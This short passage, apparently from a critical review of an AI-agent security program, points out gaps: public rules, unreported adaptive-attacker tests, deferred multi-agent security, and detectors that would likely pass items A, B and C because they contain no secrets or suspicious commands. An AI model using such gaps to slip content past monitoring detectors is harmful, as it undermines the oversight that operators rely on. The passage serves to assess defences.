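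Anyone can read the program's rules. The project has planned tests with attackers who know those rules, but it hasn't reported any such tests. Its roadmap lists security for multiple agents as a later step. The detectors would almost certainly have accepted A, B and C because they contain no secrets or suspicious commands. The snapshots would have been useful on day 22 if the department had kept one from before day 1.
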